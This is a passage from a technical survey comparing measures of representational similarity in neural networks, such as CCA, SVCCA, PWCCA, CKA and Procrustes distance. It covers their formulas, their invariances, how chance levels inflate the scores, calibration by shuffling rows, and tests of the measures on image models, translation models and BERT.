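Both measures can be written in terms of principal directions. Let uᵢ be the i-th principal direction of X and vⱼ the j-th of Y, each scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ and μⱼ be the squares of the corresponding singular values, which are proportional to the variance along each direction. If X has p directions, and Y at least as many, Kornblith and colleagues show that

mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / p

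CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²) )

The squared correlations (uᵢ · vⱼ)² are the same in both. CCA counts every pair of directions equally, and CKA multiplies each pair by the variance that the two directions hold in their own layers. In the worked example, only two pairs have a correlation above zero:

| Directions | Squared correlation | Weight in CCA | Weight in CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
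| First of X, first of Y | 1 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Second of X, second of Y | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Third of X, third of Y | 0 | 0.33 | less than 0.00000001 |

Multiplying and adding gives 0.45 for mean squared CCA and 0.75 for CKA.

The weights in the last column add up to 0.86. This is the highest CKA that X and Y could reach with their present variances, even if Y's second neuron were exactly 5f2, which would make the match perfect. X responds equally strongly to f1 and f2, whereas Y responds twice as strongly to f1 as to f2. This difference lowers CKA but does not affect CCA.

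Kornblith and colleagues deliberately gave up invariance to all invertible linear transformations because, they argue, it discards the information in the scale of directions. A CCA score is the same whether two networks match only in their strongest directions or only in their weakest. Yet networks trained from different seeds develop similar large principal components, and gradient descent, at least in linear models, learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so a transformation that changes the scales would change training. This argument concerns what a layer makes prominent. It does not refute Raghu and colleagues' case for the invariance, which concerns what the next layer could in principle read out.

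CKA's weights are also much steeper than PWCCA's. In the example, PWCCA's weights are proportional to the length of X's neurons, while CKA multiplies the squared lengths from both layers. A weak direction hardly affects CKA at all, as the scores for two lengths of the third neurons show:

| Length of the third neurons | Plain CCA | SVCCA | PWCCA, weights from X | PWCCA, weights from Y | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
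| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The steadiness has a price. If the property of interest lies in a weak direction, CKA will barely register whether the layers share it.

CCA and CKA are the ends of a continuous range. Ridge regularisation adds a constant κ to every λᵢ and μⱼ during whitening, which shrinks any direction whose squared singular value is small compared with κ. Kornblith and colleagues show that, after suitable normalisation, κ = 0 gives mean squared CCA and a very large κ gives CKA. In the example, κ = 1 gives 0.68, the same as the mean squared correlation after truncation, so a moderate κ works like truncation with a gradual cutoff. Kornblith and colleagues still advise against ridge regularisation for exploratory work, because the score then depends on a constant that someone has to choose.

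### Debiased CKA

Plain CKA is too high on average because of the diagonal of XXᵀ. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of an input's activation vector with itself, which is positive in every layer and so raises the measured similarity between any two layers, even unrelated ones.

The bias is visible in a small example with two layers of one neuron each, where each neuron outputs 1 on two of four inputs and −1 on the other two. Four inputs can be split into two pairs in three ways, so two unrelated neurons have a 1/3 chance of splitting them the same way. Their CKA is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, so it averages 1/3.

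The debiased form sets the diagonals of both matrices to zero and corrects the centring accordingly. If K is XXᵀ with a zero diagonal, rᵢ the sum of its i-th row and s the sum of all its entries, then for i ≠ j

k̃ᵢⱼ = kᵢⱼ − (rᵢ + rⱼ)/(n − 2) + s/((n − 1)(n − 2))

and the diagonal stays at zero. The same steps turn YYᵀ into a matrix with entries l̃ᵢⱼ, and debiased CKA is again the cosine between the two. Here the four-input case gives 1 when the splits coincide and −0.5 when they do not, so the average for unrelated neurons is 0. As the example shows, the debiased score can be negative. Its range is −1 to 1.

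Song and colleagues derived the unbiased form of HSIC in 2007, and Kornblith and colleagues added it to a later version of their paper. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe found that papers were still using the biased form years later, and urged researchers who compare networks with brain recordings to switch to the unbiased one. Such recordings typically have few inputs and many columns, which makes the bias severe.

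Debiased CKA is still biased, because the ratio is biased even though its numerator and the two terms in its denominator are each unbiased. In *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026), Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They also show that one does exist for the square of the corresponding distance, which subtracts one kernel matrix from the other without dividing. The usual debiased CKA also assumes that all of the layer's neurons are present. In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), Chun and colleagues found that if both the inputs and the neurons are samples from a larger population, the score can be arbitrarily low even for perfectly aligned representations, and they derived a further correction. This matters mainly for brain recordings, since a researcher can record every neuron of an artificial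 layer.

### Distances, rotations and neighbours

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced to neuroscience in 2008, also compares pairs of inputs. For each layer, RSA computes a distance between every two inputs, commonly 1 minus the correlation of their rows, and then correlates the two layers' lists of distances. The score's invariances depend on the distance used. With correlation distances, the score is sensitive to rotation, because correlating two rows subtracts each row's average over the neurons, and a rotation changes that average. Murphy and colleagues count this sensitivity as a difference between RSA and CKA, although Wu and colleagues describe RSA with correlation distances as invariant to rotation. With squared Euclidean distances, the difference disappears. The squared distance between two rows is the sum of their squared lengths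 minus twice their dot product. Subtracting the row and column means of the distance matrix removes the lengths and leaves −2 times the centred dot products, so the cosine between two such matrices equals linear CKA.

The Procrustes distance measures how far apart two layers remain after the best possible rotation or reflection of one onto the other. Its square is

d² = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 · (sum of the singular values of XᵀY)

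where Q is any rotation or reflection. If one layer has fewer neurons, columns of zeros make up the difference. Scaling both matrices to length 1 beforehand makes the distance independent of overall activity and puts it between 0 and 1.41. The worked example then gives 0.60. CKA uses the same singular values of XᵀY but squares them before adding, so a few strong matches dominate CKA, while many moderate ones count for more in the Procrustes distance. Unlike CKA, the Procrustes distance satisfies the triangle inequality: if A is close to B and B to C, then A cannot be far from C. This helps when one wants to group many networks. Smith and colleagues used Procrustes rotations in 2017 to align word vectors from different languages and, as Kornblith and colleagues report, got better results than with CCA.

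Nearest-neighbour overlap compares only the immediate surroundings of each input. One finds the input's k nearest neighbours in each representation, computes the share of neighbours that the two sets have in common, and averages over all inputs. Versions differ in the denominator. If k is 10 and the sets share 6 inputs, dividing by k gives 0.6, whereas the Jaccard version in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues divides by the 14 distinct inputs in either set and gives 0.43. The score does not change if distant groups of inputs move relative to each other, as long as each input keeps the same neighbours, so it can disagree with CKA, which large distances dominate. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), a paper on language models, uses debiased CKA as its main measure and neighbour overlap as a check, and finds the same qualitative pattern with both.

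### Similarity as agreement between readouts

These definitions all concern the geometry of a layer, and their implications for what information a later layer or a probe could extract are not obvious. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that several of the measures can be derived by considering what information can be extracted.

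Let z be a target, a list with one number for each input. Find the weights w with which X's neurons best reproduce z, subject to a penalty on w, and do the same for Y. This gives two readouts, Xw and Yv, each an attempt at the same target, and their dot product measures how well they agree. The best weights have the form

w = G⁻¹Xᵀz / n

where the matrix G expresses the penalty. Now average the agreement over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and divide by the average that each layer reaches with itself. If the penalty is on the size of the weights, so that G is a multiple of the identity matrix, the result is linear CKA. If the penalty is on the size of the readout, so that G is the layer's covariance matrix, the result is the mean squared canonical correlation.

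The measures differ because of their penalties. Reading out f3 from X takes a large weight, because X's third neuron is very weak. CKA penalises large weights, so its readout hardly uses that neuron. CCA penalises the size of the readout instead, and the large weight produces a readout no bigger than any other, so it adds no penalty. Taking f1 to f5 in turn as targets under CKA's penalty gives agreements of 10,000 for f1, 900 for f2 and 0 for the rest, leaving out constant factors. Their sum, 10,900, is the numerator of CKA. Penalising the size of both the weights and the readout gives ridge regression, and the average squared difference between the two readouts is then called the GULP distance.

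Harvey and colleagues prove that if the Procrustes distance between two layers is small, the average difference between their readouts must be small too. The reverse holds only if the difference between the two kernel matrices is concentrated in a few dimensions. When that difference is spread over many dimensions, two layers can support nearly the same readouts on average and still be far apart in Procrustes distance, so the Procrustes distance is the stricter measure.

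A linear probe is a readout of this kind with a specific target, such as whether each word is a noun. CKA and CCA average over all targets, nearly all of which are arbitrary assignments of numbers to inputs rather than linguistic properties. The average can also hide large differences in agreement between targets. Harvey and colleagues give formulas for the best and worst targets. With CCA's penalty, agreement in the example ranges from 1 down to −0.12, so for some target the two layers' readouts point in slightly opposite directions. Their results are for linear regression, and they leave classifiers, the usual form of probe, to later work.

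The table below lists each measure and the changes to a layer that leave its score the same. "Rotation" includes reflections and reordering of neurons, "scaling" means multiplying the whole layer by one positive number, and Qₓ and Qᵧ are the whitened matrices.

| Measure | Formula | Rotation | Scaling | Any invertible linear transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Σρᵢ / p | Yes | Yes | Yes |
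| Mean squared CCA | ‖QₓᵀQᵧ‖² / p | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Mean CCA after truncation | Yes | Yes | Only if truncation keeps the same subspace |
| PWCCA | Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ | Only of the layer that does not supply the weights | Yes | Only of the layer that does not supply the weights |
| Regression of X on Y | ‖QᵧᵀX‖² / ‖X‖² | Yes | Yes | Only of Y |
| Linear CKA | ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖) | Yes | Yes | No |
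| Debiased CKA | Σk̃ᵢⱼl̃ᵢⱼ / √(Σk̃ᵢⱼ² · Σl̃ᵢⱼ²) | Yes | Yes | No |
| RSA | Correlation of the two lists of distances | With Euclidean distances, but not with correlation distances | Yes | No |
| Procrustes distance | Minimum of ‖XQ − Y‖ over rotations Q | Yes | Only if both matrices are first scaled to length 1 | No |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Average share of the k nearest neighbours in common | Yes | Yes | No |

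## What the scores ignore and how sample size inflates them

CCA ignores every invertible linear transformation of a layer. CKA, which compares the similarities between inputs, ignores only rotations and overall scaling. Raghu et al. and Kornblith et al. disagree about which transformations a score should ignore, and part of their disagreement depends on how many inputs a comparison uses.

### The dispute over invariance

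Raghu and colleagues argue that a score should ignore any invertible linear transformation of a representation, because a change in the next layer's weights can undo it. The next layer receives XW + β, where W holds its weights and β a constant for each of its neurons. If an invertible matrix A turns X into XA and the weights change to A⁻¹W, the next layer receives XAA⁻¹W + β, which equals XW + β. The network then computes exactly what it did before.

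Kornblith and colleagues accept the algebra but not the conclusion, because training may not find the weights A⁻¹W. If A shrinks one direction to a hundredth of its size, the next layer needs a weight a hundred times larger to compensate. In a linear model, gradient descent learns along each direction at a speed proportional to its variance, so it would learn along this one ten thousand times more slowly. If training stops early, the network may not use that direction at all. They add that in models with more parameters than they need, even the final solution depends on the scale of the inputs. They also cite the popularity of batch normalisation, which does little except rescale, as evidence that scale matters.

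Their other reply is that scale carries information, since the large principal directions recur across seeds. Distances between inputs depend mostly on these directions, and such distances are useful in practice. Style transfer, for instance, uses distances inside a trained classifier to make one picture resemble another.

These objections don't apply to ignoring rotations, which leave all distances and dot products unchanged. Rotating the activations also doesn't change how training is likely to go if the initial weights have no preferred direction.

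### When a layer has as many dimensions as there are inputs

Ignoring every invertible linear transformation has another drawback, unrelated to training. Kornblith and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns two representations X and Y of the same n inputs, each with p neurons and rank n, meaning that its columns span n dimensions. If a score s ignores invertible linear transformations of its first argument, then X and Y get the same score against any third representation Z, s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z), whatever values they contain.

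The proof constructs a transformation that turns X into Y:

1. X has rank n, so its n rows are linearly independent. Add p − n independent rows at right angles to them. The result is a square matrix X′ with an inverse.
2. Extend Y to a square matrix Y′ in the same way.
3. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. A is invertible, because it is a product of invertible matrices, and X′A = Y′.
4. The first n rows of this equation are XA = Y.
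5. The score ignores A, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

Strictly, the theorem never applies to a matrix of centred columns, because the entries of each column add up to zero and the rank is therefore at most n − 1. But the proof works on the first n − 1 rows of both matrices. In X and in Y the last row is minus the sum of the others, so XA = Y holds for it too. The problem therefore starts at n − 1 dimensions.

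Over n inputs, each neuron's centred activations form a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions. If a layer's neurons span this space, their span includes the centred activations of every other layer. With four inputs, for example, CCA gives any three neurons with linearly independent centred activations canonical correlations of 1 with any other layer, including one made of random numbers.

Convolutional networks can easily reach this limit. The first layer of one of Kornblith and colleagues' image classifiers has 96 channels on images of 32 × 32 pixels, which makes 98,304 neurons if each position in each channel counts as a neuron. Its training set, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 images. Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural that a score could need more examples than training did. This objection is weaker for language models, whose layers typically have hundreds or thousands of neurons, because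 more text is easy to get.

Truncation helps SVCCA only to the extent that the variance is concentrated in a few directions. If 50 directions hold 99% of the variance, SVCCA compares only those 50, however many neurons the layer has. But if the variance is spread evenly over all n − 1 dimensions, truncation keeps 99% of them, and two unrelated layers still score almost 1.

### The chance level

The score of unrelated layers rises well before this limit. We can derive its expected value exactly for Gaussian representations with p₁ and p₂ dimensions, where p₁ is the smaller.

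Whitening gives each layer a set of columns of length 1 at right angles to each other. The sum of the squared canonical correlations equals the sum of the squared dot products between the two sets. Take one whitened column q of X. Because X is Gaussian and unrelated to Y, q points in a random direction in the space of n − 1 dimensions. Choose axes for this space so that the first p₂ of them span Y. The squares of q's coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/(n − 1). The part of q inside Y's subspace therefore has an expected squared length of p₂/(n − 1). Adding this up over the p₁ columns of X and dividing by p₁ gives

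expected mean squared canonical correlation = p₂ / (n − 1)

For a given number of inputs, the width of the wider layer determines the score expected by chance. Comparing a 64-dimensional layer with an unrelated 4,096-dimensional layer on 8,193 inputs gives a score of 0.5 by chance.

The table gives chance levels for two unrelated layers of 512 dimensions. SVCCA reports the plain mean, which is slightly lower than the root mean square. The plain means and the largest correlations come from random matrix theory and hold approximately for large matrices. The CKA column uses an approximation that Murphy and colleagues cite, which reduces to p/(p + n + 1) for two layers of equal width p.

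| Inputs | Mean squared correlation | Root mean square | Plain mean | Largest correlation | CKA, not debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 5,120 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.33 |

The 1 in the last row is exact. Two subspaces of 512 dimensions can't fit into 1,023 dimensions without sharing at least one direction.

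Google's tutorial reported a plain CCA score of 0.41 for two trained layers of 500 neurons on 10,000 images, but even unrelated layers of that size would score about 0.19. For SVCCA with 20 directions, the same calculation gives 0.04, which matches the tutorial's result on random noise.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) measured chance levels on independent random matrices with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 dimensions. The mean canonical correlation peaked where the number of dimensions roughly equalled the number of inputs, then fell. This fall does not make scores for wide layers more reliable. Past the peak all n − 1 correlations are 1, and the mean probably falls only because it is divided by the number of neurons, which keeps growing. SVCCA scores hardly changed with width, but the study kept a fixed, small number of directions.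 The 99% rule would not keep the number small on such noise, which has few weak directions to drop.

### Why tokens count for less than their number

The derivation assumes independent rows, but tokens from the same text are dependent because they share a topic and style, and because a language model computes each token's representation partly from neighbouring tokens. When both models respond to these shared features, chance agreement on one token tends to recur on the next.

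For a single neuron from each model, we can calculate how much the dependence between tokens reduces the effective sample size. Suppose each text has m tokens, and the activations on any two tokens of the same text have a correlation of r in the first neuron and r′ in the second. If the neurons are otherwise unrelated, this dependence multiplies the variance of their measured correlation by 1 + (m − 1)rr′. With texts of 100 tokens and r = r′ = 0.2, the factor is about 5, so 5,120 tokens are worth about 1,030 independent ones. The factor does not apply exactly to canonical correlations, because a whole layer responds to many features with different amounts of dependence. But in the extreme case, if every token's row were the average of its text, 50 texts would count as 50 inputs, however many tokens they contained.

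Repeated words inflate the score further. For example, two models might each give every word its own random list of 512 numbers, regardless of context, with the lists in one model unrelated to those in the other. If both run on 5,120 tokens containing 1,000 different words, every occurrence of "the" has the same row, so the columns of both layers lie in the same 999-dimensional space. The expected mean squared correlation is then at least 512/999, or 0.51, compared with 0.10 if no words were repeated. With 513 different words or fewer, it would normally be 1.

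Debiasing CKA does not fix this, because it removes only each token's similarity to itself. Both models still represent two separate occurrences of "the" similarly. Real language models also respond to word identity, especially in their lower layers, so any two of them will score as somewhat similar regardless of how they represent grammar or meaning.

Cui and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2022 for RSA and CKA. As Gröger and colleagues describe it, the method uses regression to remove the effects of shared input statistics. It subtracts the part of each layer's similarity matrix that the similarities between the raw inputs predict, then compares what is left. The result depends on how one describes the raw inputs. Word identity is an obvious choice for text, but regressing on it would only partly correct for the effects of word frequency or position.

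### Calibration by shuffling rows

A more general approach is to measure the chance level directly. Shuffling the rows of Y leaves all of that layer's internal structure intact but destroys its correspondence with X. Gröger and colleagues turn this into a procedure that works for any score:

1. Compute the score s for the correctly paired rows.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y and compute the score again. Repeat this K times, with K at least 200.
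3. Sort all K + 1 scores and find the threshold τ that marks the top 5%. With K = 200, this is the 191st score from the bottom.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

A score of 0.75 becomes 0.17 if the threshold is 0.70 and 0.64 if it is 0.30. A perfect score stays at 1. To get a p-value, the procedure adds one to the number of shuffled scores that are at least as high as s, then divides the total by K + 1. If the layers are unrelated and the rows interchangeable, s is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 scores, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time.

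The shuffled runs use the same program as the real one, so they have the same truncation rule and divisor. For CKA, the calibrated scores came close to the debiased ones. Calibration is most useful for measures such as SVCCA and PWCCA, which have no established debiasing correction.

Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with brain recordings from people who had viewed the same pictures, and shuffled the pictures as a control. Shuffling lowered ordinary CKA only slightly for brain scans (fMRI) and not at all for magnetic recordings (MEG), so nearly all of the apparent agreement was independent of what the people had seen. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data. With the correct pairing, it was slightly positive for fMRI and still showed no agreement for MEG.

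Simple shuffling treats all rows as interchangeable, but rows that represent tokens are not. For grouped inputs, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling either within groups or whole groups at a time. For language models, this could mean shuffling whole texts of equal length, which preserves the dependence between neighbouring tokens. Shuffling rows only among occurrences of the same word would test for agreement beyond word identity. The two random "models" above would easily pass an ordinary shuffling test but fail the same-word test.

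Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, which adds a further bias. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two with 40 each give 1,600. Calibrating each pair separately does not correct for this. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all layers of one model, take the highest score, and repeat the process to set a threshold for the maximum. In a simulation with unrelated layers, the uncorrected maximum was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with 2, while the calibrated maximum stayed level.

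### Do models converge on one representation?

Gröger and colleagues used this correction to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as networks grow, their representations become more alike, even between image and text models, because they approach a common statistical model of reality. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so chance alone could produce the same trend.

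They repeated the original design with 1,024 pairs of images and texts from Wikipedia. They compared 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with 17 vision models from five families, for a total of 204 model pairs. They averaged over each text's tokens to get one row per text. The ratio of dimensions to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, so many comparisons were well within the range where chance scores are high. For each model pair, they took the highest score over all combinations of layers.

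The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language models' ranking by performance. Gröger and colleagues computed the Procrustes row on a smaller set of 48 pairs because calibrating that measure takes more computation.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
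| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of the 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of the 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

SVCCA, also run only on the smaller set, lost its upward trend too. Neighbour overlap kept its trend, as expected, because its chance level is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours, regardless of width. Debiasing already removes most of the effect of width from CKA, so the drop in debiased CKA after calibration probably came mainly from removing the effect of searching over more layers.

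All 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than chance, on both global and local measures, but the growth of global similarity with capability largely disappeared. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They call this revised claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A Gaussian kernel narrow enough to register only very short distances supports the part about distance, because its raw scores were near 1 but its calibrated scores were near zero. Comparing video models with the same language models on 1,024 videos gave a similar pattern, although neighbour overlap rose clearly only for the larger video models.

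The evidence against global convergence is weaker than the evidence for local convergence. A correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though much reduced. With only 1,024 inputs for layers of up to 8,192 dimensions, a modest global trend could be hard to detect. Repeating the comparison with 50,000 inputs would test for such a trend more directly than any correction.

### Noise and the amount of training data

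The similarity score expected by chance depends on the number of inputs compared. The number of training examples also affects the score, but it does so by changing the networks themselves. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of identical networks on separate data sets from the same source and measured how similar their hidden layers became.

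Their simplest case has an exact solution. A fixed weighted sum of 200 input features, plus random noise, produces the targets. Two linear networks with one hidden layer each learn the task from their own examples. Let S be the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the true weights divided by that of the noise, and let a be the number of training examples divided by the number of input features. Starting from small weights, each hidden layer ends up responding along essentially one direction. Assuming that the inputs of both data sets have the same principal directions, the correlation between the two layers' responses is

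ρ = S / (S + 1/(a − 1)) if a > 1

ρ = aS / (S + 1/(1 − a)) if a < 1

With only one direction in each layer, ρ is also the canonical correlation, so SVCCA would return it on a large enough set of inputs. For S = 5, ρ is 0.36 with half as many examples as features, 0.83 with twice as many and 0.98 with ten times as many. For S = 1, the values are 0.17, 0.50 and 0.90. When there are as many examples as features, ρ falls to zero at any noise level, because the network has just enough freedom to fit every example exactly, including the noise. Some directions hardly vary in the training inputs, so fitting the noise along them takes very large weights. These weights differ between networks because each network fits different noise.

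Umar and Laio measure how well an input's nearest neighbour in one layer predicts its neighbours in the other. They use this instead of SVCCA or CKA because they also study nonlinear networks, where a linear match may miss real agreement. For the linear networks, simulations agreed with the theory. Nonlinear networks with 20 hidden neurons behaved similarly. Their agreement was lowest when the numbers of training examples and parameters were about equal, though it did not fall to zero. Convolutional networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10, with 100 to 25,000 images each, also behaved similarly. Replacing some labels with random ones, which acts as noise, lowered the agreement throughout.

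Higher agreement between networks did not always accompany better performance. In the linear case with fewer examples than features, networks trained on cleaner data could agree more even when they generalised worse. In another comparison, a nonlinear network made larger errors than a linear one trained on the same data, yet its hidden layer predicted the linear network's neighbours better than the reverse. A low score between two models, even after calibration, may therefore reflect noisy or scarce training data rather than a difference in what the models were trained to do.

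## Tests of the measures on known cases

Nobody knows the true similarity of two layers, so researchers can't check a similarity score directly. They can find cases where they have good reason to expect layer A to be closer to layer B than to layer C, and count how often a measure reproduces that order. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, base such expectations on either design or behaviour. In tests based on design, the experimenter trains groups of networks in different ways and expects networks within a group to be more alike than networks from different groups. In tests based on behaviour, the experimenter expects networks that make different predictions to have different representations too.

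### Matching layers across seeds

Kornblith and colleagues used a test of the first kind. They trained ten copies of a small ten-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. For each layer of each network, they looked for the most similar layer in each of the other networks and counted the match as correct if it was at the same depth. They left out the last layer, which outputs the class scores, so nine candidates remained and guessing would be right 11% of the time.

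They repeated the test on the encoders of ten English–German translation models. These models were Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and the encoder is the half that reads the source sentence. The rows were the 75,804 tokens of 3,000 sentences. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, so guessing would be correct about 8% of the time. A sublayer performs four operations in order: it normalises each token's activations, multiplies each neuron by a learned factor, applies either attention or a small feed-forward network, and adds the result to the sublayer's input. The representation can be taken after any of these operations. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

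| Measure | Image networks | Transformer: after normalising | After scaling | After attention or feed-forward | After adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
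| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |

On the image networks, linear CKA was almost always right, while the CCA measures had accuracies near or below chance. Changing SVCCA's truncation threshold did not help. PWCCA's accuracy of 11.1% is exactly what picking the same layer every time would give.

Differences in width probably explain part of this failure. If every position in every channel counts as a neuron, the first layer of these classifiers has 16,384 neurons, while the last one compared has 64. The chance level of CCA rises with the width of the wider layer. Even on all 50,000 training images, an unrelated layer would have an expected mean squared correlation of 0.33 with the first layer, so CCA tends to match layers to the widest ones even when they are unrelated. Width can't explain the whole failure, because mean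 CCA did much worse than a measure that always chose the same layer.

The Transformer's sublayers all have the same width, and there are far more tokens than neurons. Every measure did much better than guessing here, and CKA no longer led. PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four positions, and ordinary SVCCA beat it at two. The CCA measures' failure on image networks is therefore a poor reason to dismiss their results on language models, if the layers have equal widths and the sample is large.

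The Transformer results also show a drawback of CCA's invariance. Multiplying each neuron by its own factor is an invertible linear transformation, so scaling leaves CCA scores unchanged, while linear CKA's accuracy rises from 78.6% to 95.6%. After scaling, CKA also shows that attention sublayers resemble each other more than they resemble feed-forward sublayers. This pattern recurs across seeds, but CCA can't detect it at this position.

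The test assumes that the most similar layer is the one at the same depth, but two networks trained from different seeds could reach the same intermediate result at different depths. In a Transformer, each sublayer adds to its input, so neighbouring representations may be nearly the same. Confusing sublayer 5 with sublayer 6 would then be a small error, but the test counts it the same as confusing sublayer 5 with sublayer 12. For the image networks, CKA's 99.3% accuracy supports the assumption, since no measure could find a correspondence so reliably if it did not exist. Where no measure does well, low accuracy could mean either that the measures fail or that the assumption is wrong.

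High accuracy is also limited evidence, because a layer may be recognisable by superficial traits, such as how its variance is distributed over the principal directions. Linear CKA responds to that distribution as well as to the directions themselves.

### Seeds, depth and deleted directions

Layer matching only ranks the layers of another network. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) began with a stricter requirement that the same layer in networks trained from different seeds should differ less than layers at very different depths. They used BERT, Google's 2018 language model, which learns by filling in missing words. The version they tested has 12 layers of 768 neurons. They compared five pairs of models that differed only in their seed.

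Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of the other model, which was trained from a different seed, than from any other layer of its own model. Under CKA, the two seventh layers were closer together than layers 4 and 7, or 7 and 10, of a single model. The Procrustes distance, which measures the difference that remains after the best rotation, gave an intermediate result. Layers of one model were farther apart than the same layer across seeds once they were separated by four or five layers.

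PWCCA can fail here and still succeed at matching Transformer layers, because matching doesn't involve comparing distances between networks with distances within a single network. Ding and colleagues suggest that the random seed mainly adds noise to the weak principal directions. This noise carries over between layers of the same network, and CCA gives it too much weight.

Their second requirement was that a measure should detect when a layer loses information. They deleted the principal directions of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the weakest, and trained a probe on the remaining directions to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They counted a deletion as detectable once the distance between the original and reduced layers exceeded the typical distance between models trained with different random seeds.

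| Measure | Share of directions deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point (80% at the start, 50% by guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA missed the loss of more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing, because the few strongest directions dominate its score.

Ding and colleagues did not test SVCCA, but under its usual definition it could not detect any of these deletions. Every direction in the reduced layer also exists in the original, so SVCCA returns 1 no matter how many directions were deleted. A CCA measure can detect the deletions only if it counts the missing directions as correlations of zero, as Ding and colleagues' formulas do.

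### Correlating distance with behaviour

Both requirements rest on intuition, and the first one turns out to be partly wrong. Ding and colleagues therefore replaced them with a procedure that scores any measure against behaviour:

1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as seed or depth.
2. Choose an accuracy that depends on the representation, and take the representation with the highest accuracy as the reference.
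3. For every representation, compute its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
4. Compute the rank correlation between distances and accuracy differences.

They applied this to four collections of BERT models. The first contains all 12 layers of ten models with different seeds. Accuracy here is the accuracy of a probe. The second contains the upper layers of ten models, each in 14 versions with different numbers of directions deleted.

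The third collection contains 100 copies of one pretrained model. Other researchers had trained each copy further, from a different seed, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies do about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy ranges from 0 to nearly 60% on HANS, a set of pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words. The fourth collection contains 100 smaller models, with ten seeds for pretraining and ten for the later training, tested on sentence pairs where the answer depends on antonyms or numbers.

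| What varies | Accuracy | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and depth | Probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and depth | Probe, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted directions | Probe, film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Seed of the later training | HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

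The high values in the first two rows are weak evidence that a measure can detect fine distinctions. Probe accuracy depends strongly on depth and only weakly on the seed, so any measure that tracks depth will score well.

The HANS result is more informative, because Ding and colleagues computed the distances on ordinary sentence pairs, where the models behave alike, and the distances still partly predicted which models would fail on the unusual ones. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.57 for PWCCA and 0.19 for CKA. For the plain mean of the canonical correlations, the measure in the study closest to SVCCA, the correlation averaged 0.58 over all layers, slightly more than for PWCCA. Some of the sensitivity to seeds that had looked like a defect of PWCCA therefore reflects real differences between the models.

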